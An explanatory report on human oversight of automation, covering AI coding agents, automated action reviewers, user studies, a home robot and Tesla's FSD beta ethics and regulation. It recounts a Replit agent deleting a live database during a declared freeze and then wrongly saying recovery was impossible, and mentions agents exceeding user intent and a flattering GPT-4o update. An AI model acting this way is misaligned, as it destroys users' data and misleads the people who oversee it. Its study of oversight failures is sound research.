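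These reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught 90.3 percent of similar cases in artificial tests, and they warn that it offers no guarantees.

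The automated check was itself a research preview at first, so customers were testing the replacement for their own supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments because it might still allow risky actions.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. As in Bainbridge's irony, the user keeps the hardest decisions but gets less practice at making them. Rarer prompts could also help, though, because people may read a prompt more carefully if it usually signals a problem. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer objected to only about 1 percent of the actions that would once have produced a prompt. Now the user sees a prompt only when the reviewer has objected.

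Users also give up some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial products, criticizes them for often making customers choose between answering constant prompts and accepting an AI reviewer they have little or no say over. Customers may still have to deal with the consequences when that reviewer is wrong.

### Checking the work without finding the flaw

Users also have to judge the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote flawed code. In the hardest cases, the code passed the supplied tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because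 the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden flaws. The researchers traced where they went wrong:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

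The biggest drop came when participants had to decide what to check. In five cases, they had the evidence in front of them but did not recognize it, much like the drivers on Volvo's track who looked at the obstacle and hit it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the flaw remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came directly after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people, but drivers in the simulator also went back to monitoring less once the car stopped swerving.

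Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to use a browser agent that showed its steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped another small group find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made people more confident when they missed an error.

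Professional experience only partly solves the problem of poor supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The developers also planned with the agent and set limits before it began, which a driver who has only chosen a destination has little opportunity to do.

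Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may not look as closely at the actions it takes while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help, as 70 percent of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who were not. Because heavy users may be more likely both to know of problems and to approve actions this way, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and the difference remained. All these figures are self-reported.

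The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analyzed. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect on their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than what the user wants, so a system that learns from past approvals could mistake fatigue for trust. Companies that train driving software on a lack of intervention face the same problem.

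### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin asked about restoring the database, the agent replied that this would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

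Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but nothing in the system enforced the instruction, so this failure differed from a careless click on "approve." The agent then claimed that the data was gone, which nearly made a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin later told Fortune that the same deletion would have happened again, but that with more experience he would have challenged that claim. Much of the public account comes from his posts. The agent's own explanation, that it had panicked, is weak evidence of the cause because language models can give plausible but false explanations of their behavior.

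Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and worked on a mode in which users could plan without the agent changing anything. Most of these changes limit what an agent can destroy, so they protect customers even when nobody is watching closely.

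### How the task differs from driving

Users can take hours to answer a permission prompt, and pausing an agent is usually safe, whereas a car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash. Using the extra time seems to help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But Anthropic's testers also had time to read the dangerous command, and most approved it. The evidence from cars about complacency therefore applies better to agents than the evidence about reaction times. Users who switch prompts off also lose the extra time, because an agent can delete files faster than a person can read what it is doing.

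Software mistakes are often easier to undo than car crashes. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made this estimate, often without knowing what happened later. At that rate, an agent would take one or two irreversible actions in every 200, on average. Backups can make many errors harmless, as Replit's eventually did. Drivers have no equivalent of a backup, so measures that work for software may do little for cars.

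Knowledge matters more for supervising software agents than for supervising cars. Nearly every driver can recognize a red light, but a customer who can't program may be unable to tell a harmless command from a destructive one. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden flaws, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference. These results are a stronger reason to train users than the driving experiments are, although the training would have to teach programming rather than familiarity with the product.

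The people harmed are usually less visible than a pedestrian. They include people whose records an agent deletes or exposes, and colleagues who share a system with the agent's user. Physical harm is also possible. About a third of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving six of the survey's seven kinds of action without close review more often than the others did.

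### NEO and the remote operator

Home robots reintroduce the risk of physical injury, but some makers assign part of the work to their own employees rather than the owner. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. NEO was to do simple tasks by itself. For harder ones, the owner could let a 1X employee see through its cameras and control it remotely, and 1X would use the recordings to train the robot. The company said owners would approve these sessions and could mark areas of the home as off limits.

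Like an FSD customer, a NEO household buys the product and supplies the data, but a company employee operates the robot for the hardest tasks. This should produce better training examples than a driver's corrections, because the operator demonstrates the whole task instead of reacting after something has gone wrong. The company can also train its operators, limit their hours and check their work.

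Most of the evidence on complacency does not apply while the operator is controlling the robot, because the operator is doing the task rather than watching a machine do it. But the operator sees only what the cameras show, with some delay, and may not know that a child is about to come through the door. The household no longer has to watch the robot, but its members and their guests lose privacy because the operator can see them through the cameras.

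The arrangement also leaves open who watches the robot when it works alone. If the owner does, the evidence from cars applies again, and an owner who bought a robot to save time has little reason to stand beside it. If an employee watches several robots that seldom need help, the job is much like that of Mackworth's participants or the Uber operator in Tempe. As NEO gets better at household work, it will spend more of its time working alone, with either the owner or an employee watching, unless 1X decides that nobody needs to.

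## Consent of customers and bystanders, and the case for early release

The buyer of a home robot agrees to have it in the house, but a visiting child does not. On public roads, each FSD customer drives past thousands of people who have not agreed to its use. Medical research has the most detailed standard for judging whether people have agreed to a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists regard consent as valid only if the person is capable of deciding, has the relevant information and chooses freely.

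In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) require researchers to tell people that they are taking part in research and to explain its purpose, foreseeable risks, benefits and alternatives. The explanation must begin with the key facts, in language participants can understand. Participants may leave at any time without penalty, and the consent form can't ask them to release the sponsor from liability for negligence. A committee called an institutional review board must normally approve the study first.

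The Common Rule does not bind Tesla. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, if the agency has adopted the rule, as the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?* explains. The Food and Drug Administration imposes similar duties on drug companies that pay for their own trials, but carmakers developing driver-assistance software face no equivalent. If a university used a federal grant to lend people Teslas and study how they supervise FSD, it would normally need a review board's approval and every participant's consent. Tesla did not need either one to send the beta to customers and learn from their recordings.

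Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, finds no good moral reason for this gap and warns that researchers can exploit it. For a study published in 2014, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users, without their knowledge, to see whether this affected the mood of their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the results, and Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen points out that others could deliberately use the same route to evade review, but does not accuse the Cornell researchers of doing so.

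Beta testers are in some ways like research subjects, which is a reason to hold a car company to a medical standard of consent. They take a risk that nobody has measured well, and the company learns about it partly from what happens to them. People buy motorcycles without signing a research consent form, but they can find out roughly how dangerous motorcycles are.

### What Tesla disclosed

Tesla's first warning to FSD customers was unusually blunt. Tesla said the car might do the wrong thing at the worst time, and told customers not to become complacent and to be ready to act immediately, especially around blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces, Axios reported. When Tesla released a major new version in 2021, Musk wrote that "there will be unknown issues, so please be paranoid," according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks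 Safeguards*.

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, propose that companies running such tests should, at a minimum, tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks and give them a real chance to opt out. They argue that ordinary license agreements do not meet this standard. Tesla's early warnings explained the risks better than a typical license agreement does, but they did not tell customers how often the car made dangerous mistakes.

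The warnings also left out the risk that customers' attention would lapse. Tesla told customers not to become complacent, but people can't reliably prevent complacency by deciding to. Millar and Heppner treat inattention as a side effect of the technology. They cite research suggesting that drivers may look away from the road 33 percent more with automation and stop watching for 45 seconds or longer. A medicine label warns that the drug may cause drowsiness, rather than just telling patients to stay awake. A comparable FSD warning would explain that many people watch less carefully once the car has driven well for a while.

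Consent can also go out of date. The Common Rule provides for telling participants about new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. In October 2020, Tesla's testers received a changed system with the same release notes as before, so they could not consider the changes when deciding whether to continue.

A product's name can undermine a good warning. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, told Axios that the name "Full Self-Driving" was deceptive and would probably lead to more crashes and deaths. Customers may read a warning once, but they use the name whenever they talk about the product. But the interviews with Autopilot users suggest that most owners roughly understand what their car can do. The name probably misleads people most before they buy and in their first weeks. After that, the car's good driving may do more than the name to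 convince them it doesn't need watching.

### Payment and the freedom to stop

Most early testers were clearly willing. They asked for access, and from 2021 many tried to earn it with a high Safety Score. They could also switch the system off at any moment by pressing the brake, whereas someone who leaves a drug trial may still have the drug in their body.

Customers are less free to decline or leave a beta when they have already paid for the product. Under the Common Rule, participants who leave a study must not lose any benefit to which they are otherwise entitled. Tesla had sold FSD as a package that would gain functions over time, and some owners bought it before the beta existed. The beta was then their only way to get automated steering on city streets, so those who declined to supervise unfinished software had to go without a function they had paid for.

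Money already spent can also influence people who are free to stop. An owner who paid $8,000 in 2020 may keep using a disappointing system to avoid feeling that the money was wasted. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly this affects FSD owners. Subscriptions should weaken the effect, because a subscriber who quits loses at most a month's fee of $99.

### What permission covers the data

A driver who agrees to the risk has not necessarily agreed to supply data. The Common Rule requires researchers to explain how confidential they will keep identifiable records and whether they might reuse the data after removing identifying details. In November 2021, Tesla asked FSD testers to let it collect images from the car's exterior and cabin cameras, linked to its identification number, after a collision or serious safety risk.

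In its request, Tesla specified when it would collect the cabin images, but testers also needed to understand how the company might use them. The images can help engineers improve the system, but they can also help Tesla show that a driver was not watching, which it could use against the tester in a later dispute.

A customer who withdraws consent can stop sharing future recordings, but Tesla can't easily remove what a network has already learned from old ones. The customer also can't consent on behalf of the pedestrians, cyclists and neighbors whom the outside cameras film.

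### People who cannot refuse

Some bystanders have objected forcefully to being part of a road test. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of Waymo's self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) recounts that one couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test." Waymo used trained safety drivers in its tests, but better supervision only reduces the danger to bystanders and does not give them a choice about taking part.

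Bryan Reimer of MIT told Consumer Reports that drivers of FSD cars may have some awareness of the added risk, but other road users do not know they are near a test vehicle. A customer's FSD car looks like any other Tesla, so a cyclist wouldn't know to give it more room.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, points out that a company often can't identify everyone a technology may affect, so it can't ask them all for consent. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto a technology, however much it benefited others. If a car passes 1,000 people on a trip and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 37 percent.

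Mollen argues that failing to identify bystanders undermines other protections. If researchers don't know who took part, they can't inform people afterwards, compensate them or give vulnerable people extra protection. Bystanders can still benefit from protections that don't depend on knowing who they are.

Millar and Heppner borrow two rules for testing from medicine. The first is that a test should not deprive people of existing safeguards, just as doctors should not withhold an effective treatment to try a new one. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to reduce the chance of erratic behavior. FSD does better here, since Tesla's own data record emergency braking while the system is on. The second rule is that testers should report harm publicly and perhaps stop the test if the harm exceeds an agreed limit. NHTSA collects crash reports but sets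 no such limit, and Tesla keeps important parts of its reports confidential.

Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong to impose a risk on someone who escapes unharmed, and Maheshwari and Nyholm compare several accounts. According to Rahul Kumar, road users are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. If FSD with a customer watching is as safe as ordinary driving, it seems to wrong no one on this account. Aaron James instead emphasizes people's interest in controlling the risks they face.

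Maheshwari and Nyholm themselves object to domination, in which one party has unchecked power to impose risks on people who can't avoid or contest them. A low crash rate would not remove this objection, because the company could still release a worse version without asking the people exposed to it. Those people would need some control over the company's decisions, for example through an independent authority that could refuse a release. Tesla's power has some checks, since NHTSA can order recalls and victims can sue, but these usually come after a problem has appeared on the road.

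### Ordinary traffic, new drivers and elected governments

Using a road is weak evidence of consent to its dangers, because few people can avoid roads. At most, road users accept the ordinary risks of traffic under existing rules, which do not include the risk from a drunk driver. Defenders of public testing can reply that road users have also accepted the risk from FSD, but this reply works only if supervised cars add no unusual danger.

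Tesla's dashboard of crash data is better evidence of safety for people in cars than for pedestrians. It counts a crash only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h or an airbag or similar restraint goes off. If a 1,900-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. A crash could therefore kill a pedestrian without meeting the speed criterion, and it might not set off a restraint either.

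Another reply is that governments let teenagers drive, although inexperienced drivers crash more often. The comparison has some force, because nobody asks pedestrians to approve each new driver. But new drivers usually have to practice under supervision and pass a test, and many US states restrict when beginners may drive and whom they may carry. FSD did not have to pass a driving test before its US release. A software fault can also affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a beginner drives only one car. At April 2026 usage levels, an error that occurs once in a million miles would occur about 29 times a day. However, Tesla can also correct a fault in every car with one update.

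These rules for beginners suggest that approval by a government representing the people at risk is a better substitute for individual consent. Van de Poel proposes such approval but warns that a majority might demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people, so he adds conditions about fairness, influence and the right to withdraw.

No public authority approved FSD before its US release in 2020. According to Axios, NHTSA said that Tesla had briefed the agency, which would monitor the technology closely. One could argue that lawmakers approve whatever they choose not to forbid, but this is less convincing when a company releases something new before they have had time to consider it.

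A proposal in Fortune (2015) would have required self-driving car companies to have review boards with members from the companies, the public, government, law and ethics. Such a board could examine a test plan before release, although it would need real independence to stop a valuable product. The EU's AI Act already requires informed consent for some real-world tests of AI, as Mollen notes, but that leaves out bystanders whom nobody can identify.

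### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to know its risks and benefits. After more than 10 billion miles, FSD no longer fully fits that description. But each major update can change how the car behaves, and customers begin using the new version before there is much experience with it on the road. The table applies van de Poel's conditions to FSD's release in the United States.

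| Condition | FSD in the United States |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Doubtful, since employed drivers could have done more of the testing |
| Monitoring of risks, with respect for privacy | Extensive recording, but limited public data |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Tesla can change the software remotely |
| Containment of risks | Driver monitoring, but few limits on where customers drive |
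| Gradual expansion | Yes at first, then open to every North American buyer in November 2022 |
| Flexibility and no lock-in | Easy to change the software, harder to replace hardware in cars already sold |
| No loss of resilience | Drivers may lose practice at driving by hand |
| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Yes, though researchers dispute its size |
| Clear responsibilities | Clear in the instructions, often disputed after a crash |
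| Informed subjects | Customers partly, bystanders usually not |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | None before release |
| Influence over the experiment | Customers can send feedback, bystanders have no direct say |
| Right to withdraw | Customers yes, bystanders no |
| Protection of vulnerable people | No special consent or protection for children and others on foot |
| Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Customers gain convenience, bystanders share the danger |
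| Reversible harm, or compensation | Deaths are irreversible, and families may have to sue |

Van de Poel treats the conditions as moral obligations that stronger reasons can override, so nobody can judge FSD by counting how many it meets. FSD does best on the conditions Tesla can meet through engineering and worst on those that require agreement from outsiders. Tesla could improve some of the weak points without ending the beta, for example by publishing more data or limiting new versions to certain roads at first.

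### How delay can cost lives

A strong enough benefit might override some of these conditions, and delay also harms people who never agreed to it. In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND tried to answer that question.

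RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios for how automated cars might arrive, spread and improve. One policy allowed the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while others waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, it did so in every combination the researchers explored, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives.

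A simplified example shows where such a large benefit can come from. Suppose 35,000 people a year would die without automation, and automated cars replace one-fifth of all driving as soon as they are available. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 35,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 700 lives a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would save 6,300. With early release, the cars stay at 10 percent for ten years and then reach 90 percent. Without it, developers learn more slowly and release a car that is 90 percent safer only after 15 years. By then, early release has saved:

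10 × 700 + 5 × 6,300 = 38,500 lives

Without faster learning, the cars would stay at 10 percent for all 15 years, and early release would save only 10,500 lives. Almost three-quarters of the benefit therefore comes from reaching the much safer car five years sooner, so the argument depends heavily on how much faster developers learn from public use.

In the same example, if the first cars were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, early release would cause 7,000 more deaths in the first ten years but still save 24,500 lives overall. Counting only total deaths would then justify releasing a car known to be worse, even though the people killed early on had not agreed to die for later road users. RAND avoids this moral problem by starting with a car that is already somewhat safer than human drivers. Van de Poel's conditions on fairness and compensation address the same problem.

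A small safety advantage is hard to establish before release. At a rate of about 0.5 major crashes per million miles, developers would need roughly 1.5 billion miles of driving to detect a 10 percent reduction reliably. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take more than 200 years to cover that distance. This supports some form of wider release, but the first customers and the people around them would then be helping to find out whether the car is safer.

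Musk made a version of this argument in 2016, when he claimed that Autopilot, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, and that delaying its release for fear of bad press or legal liability would therefore be morally wrong. If the safety claim was true, his conclusion is hard to dismiss. But the condition "used correctly" leaves out the main problem with supervision, which is that some drivers will predictably use the system incorrectly.

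OpenAI argued in 2023 that releasing AI gradually gives people and governments time to adapt, and that a company can't foresee every use and abuse in a laboratory. Van de Poel's framework lends some support to this. He builds on a dilemma described by David Collingridge. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too established to change. Introducing the technology in small steps and watching what happens is one way to address this dilemma.

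A small step in capability can still expose many people at once. OpenAI had already begun sending an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users when it recognized that the update made the model too flattering. This shows the value of real use, but a smaller release might have taught the company much the same while exposing fewer people. OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, more gradually, offering it at first only to subscribers on an expensive plan.

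### Whether the argument covers supervised cars

RAND modeled highly automated cars, which do not depend on a customer to catch their errors. FSD's safety depends on the car and driver together, and researchers dispute how much safer that combination is. Tesla's own comparison suggests a substantial benefit, while IIHS found no convincing evidence that older partial automation reduced crashes. The benefit in the example's first ten years may therefore be larger than RAND's 10 percent, or zero.

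The argument from learning is stronger for Tesla, because its fleet encounters rare events that a test crew would almost never meet. However, Tesla can learn much of this without having customers supervise unfinished software. Their cars also record manual driving, and engineers can test new versions on the recordings. Customers' use of FSD adds evidence about situations that the system creates, such as what happens after it chooses the wrong lane.

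Waymo developed driverless cars using employees as supervisors, which weakens the claim that a company must use customers. Tesla might answer that Waymo's cars operate only in selected areas and that a customer fleet can learn to drive almost anywhere. That is a reasonable argument for collecting data widely, but a weaker one for dropping entry requirements or admitting people without training.

The RAND argument compares release with waiting, but Tesla had options in between. It could have employed supervisors for new versions, limited customers to roads where the system had performed well, or required instruction and stricter monitoring. Each would have slowed the release or raised its cost, and some would have reduced the number of miles driven. Defenders of the actual release have to show that these delays would have led to more deaths than the precautions prevented, and RAND's model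 does not settle that question.

### Who takes the blame

The instructions make it easy to blame a customer who fails to catch an error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had limited control over what went wrong. The term compares this person, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

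Elish's examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. The people who designed and managed the plant had made the operators' mistake likely.

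The crash in Tempe followed a similar course. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the operator. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber, as Millar and Heppner note. Yet Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and, according to the NTSB, supervised its operators poorly.

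Elish sees the same risk in Tesla's approach. In 2015, Musk said that Autopilot's steering was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off" but that drivers could not give up responsibility, which left them to answer for the system's failures.

One objection is that drivers have much more control than this suggests. They choose to use FSD, can override it in a moment and receive clear instructions to watch the road. Someone who sleeps, drinks or reads a phone at the wheel has made a dangerous choice, and poor design does not excuse it. Not everyone who fails to supervise the system is a victim of the manufacturer. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk, and the driver in San Antonio kept looking at a screen after two alerts.

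The reply works less well for people who try to follow the instructions. Some drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle they were looking at. They could have braked, but most of them expected the car to act. Elish's idea fits these drivers better than it fits those who chose to stop watching, because telling them to pay attention would not have solved the problem.

Even when the driver is clearly at fault, the company may be too. If 1 percent of FSD's 1.74 million subscriptions belonged to people who regularly stopped watching the road, that would be 17,400 people. Tesla could not know in advance which of them would crash, but it could foresee that some would. It also controls the driver monitoring, the roads on which FSD works and how the car responds to an inattentive driver. A Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and Tesla in 2025. The company's share matters especially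 to bystanders, because the company can make changes that protect people from drivers who ignore its warnings.

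## United States: recalls, investigations and court cases

American law leaves most of these changes to the company until something goes wrong. A carmaker certifies for itself that a new model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and can then sell it without prior approval. None of these standards tests how well software drives through an intersection, so Tesla did not have to certify FSD's driving when it released the beta.

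NHTSA intervenes after cars are on the road. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the company must notify owners and fix it for free. NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants one. It can then order a recall, although companies usually agree to one first. Tesla can send software repairs by wireless download, so its software recalls seldom require a workshop visit.

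According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla itself certified that its robotaxi, the Cybercab, met every applicable federal safety standard. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how much the certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

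### Were the customers test drivers?

States have their own rules for testing automated cars. California requires one permit to test an "autonomous vehicle" on public roads and another to deploy it, and test drivers must be the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees. These rules cover Levels 3 to 5 of automation. Tesla had a testing permit, but in letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, it presented FSD as a Level 2 feature, which customers could use without a permit.

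Widen and Koopman disputed the Level 2 classification of Tesla's system in their JURIST essay. The J3016 standard bases a feature's level on what the manufacturer intends it to do, and the 2021 version adds that a Level 4 design does not become Level 2 because a test driver is watching it. Tesla advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." Widen and Koopman also noted that Tesla, in its letters, described the system's current abilities and a future "final release" but avoided stating what it was trying to build.

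The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reached a similar conclusion in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* by separating what a system can safely do now from what its developer hopes it will do. FSD was driver assistance by the first measure and automated driving by the second. California's legislature had written rules for tests in which a human watches and takes over when necessary. If human supervision exempted a car from those rules, they would cover no supervised tests.

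The critics disagreed about which rule Tesla had broken. Smith regarded the beta customers as Tesla's designated test drivers. Widen and Koopman argued that designated test drivers drive the manufacturer's cars, while these customers drove their own, so the release was an unlicensed deployment.

Smith acknowledges that their case has a weak point, because California's regulations cited an older version of J3016 that lacked the sentence about test drivers. Intent is also hard to use as a test, since many companies hope their driver assistance will one day drive on its own. In 2016 Smith had doubted that the testing rules covered Autopilot, because Tesla did not call it self-driving and owners used it mainly to get somewhere. By 2021, however, Tesla was using the words "self-driving" and "beta," and Musk had explained that the company could not test every configuration internally, "hence public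 beta."

In 2016, the California DMV revoked the registrations of test cars that Uber was running without permits. But it accepted Tesla's classification of FSD as a Level 2 system, and although it said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering, it has continued to treat FSD as driver assistance. An untrained customer could therefore supervise FSD on California's streets without the permit and training that a Waymo employee needed for the same task.

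### The first recalls of FSD Beta

In October 2021 NHTSA questioned Tesla about non-disclosure terms that discouraged beta users from sharing unfavorable information about the software. The agency was concerned that the terms could keep users from reporting safety problems to it, and Tesla soon dropped them. Because NHTSA acts after release, it depends heavily on what owners report. When it opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations four years later, 44 of the 58 incidents came from complaints to the agency.

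In autumn 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because version 10.3 of FSD Beta could give false collision warnings and brake unexpectedly. In February 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars that it had programmed to roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when they detected nobody nearby. This broke traffic law, but because Tesla had designed the cars to do it, even an attentive customer might have taken it for normal behavior. Tesla knew of no crashes from it and disabled the function with an update.

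A year later, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, nearly the whole beta fleet. NHTSA had concluded that FSD could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection without stopping fully at a stop sign, drive through a yellow light without due caution and respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall and sent out an update.

NHTSA is now investigating FSD for driving straight from turn-only lanes, among other violations, so at least one of these problems came back or never went away. Between the recall and this investigation, Tesla replaced most of FSD's hand-written rules with a trained network. A repair to the old rules would not automatically carry over to the network, though NHTSA has not established that the repair was lost this way. A recall fixes a particular version, and Tesla does not have to prove that the next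 version keeps the fix.

### Two million cars with stronger warnings

The largest recall addressed drivers' supervision of Autopilot. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021 and examined roughly 1,000 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot. It had concluded, according to its filing, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." The update added checks when a driver switched on the steering function, used it off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would eventually lose access to the steering function.

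The recall delivered its software update to nearly all the affected cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,917,593 of 2,031,220 cars, or 94 percent, as repaired by July 2024. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the share at almost 99 percent by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a visit to a dealer usually reach a much smaller share. But NHTSA's figures count cars that received the update and don't measure whether anyone supervised better afterwards.

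NHTSA doubted that Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot and began investigating in April 2024. By then it knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. Some crashes would happen even with a useful remedy, so that number means little without the miles driven, and NHTSA's own test is better evidence. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

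The remedy also relied on the drivers it was meant to restrain, because part of it required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Auto Dealer Today reported that Tesla had made further changes outside the recall that appeared to address the same concerns, and that NHTSA asked why the recall had not included them. The agency does not seem to have published a conclusion. In January 2026 Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada, so new buyers no longer get the system that the recall was meant to fix.

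### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating how FSD behaves at intersections. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light, in at least some cases after first stopping correctly. Other cars crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road.

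Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's police and transportation authority, and Tesla has since taken action there. After-the-fact regulation works best in cases like this, where an error recurs in one place and engineers can find its cause. Testing before release would probably not have included that intersection.

Earlier investigations mostly examined whether drivers were attentive enough. In this one, NHTSA is also examining whether FSD sometimes acts so suddenly as to "forestall the driver's supervision." If a car stops at a red light and then moves off while the light is still red, an attentive driver has perhaps a second or two to brake before reaching crossing traffic. Lee and colleagues found that supervisors react later than people driving by hand, which uses up some of that time. If many of FSD's errors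 are this abrupt, better driver monitoring will not prevent the crashes they cause.

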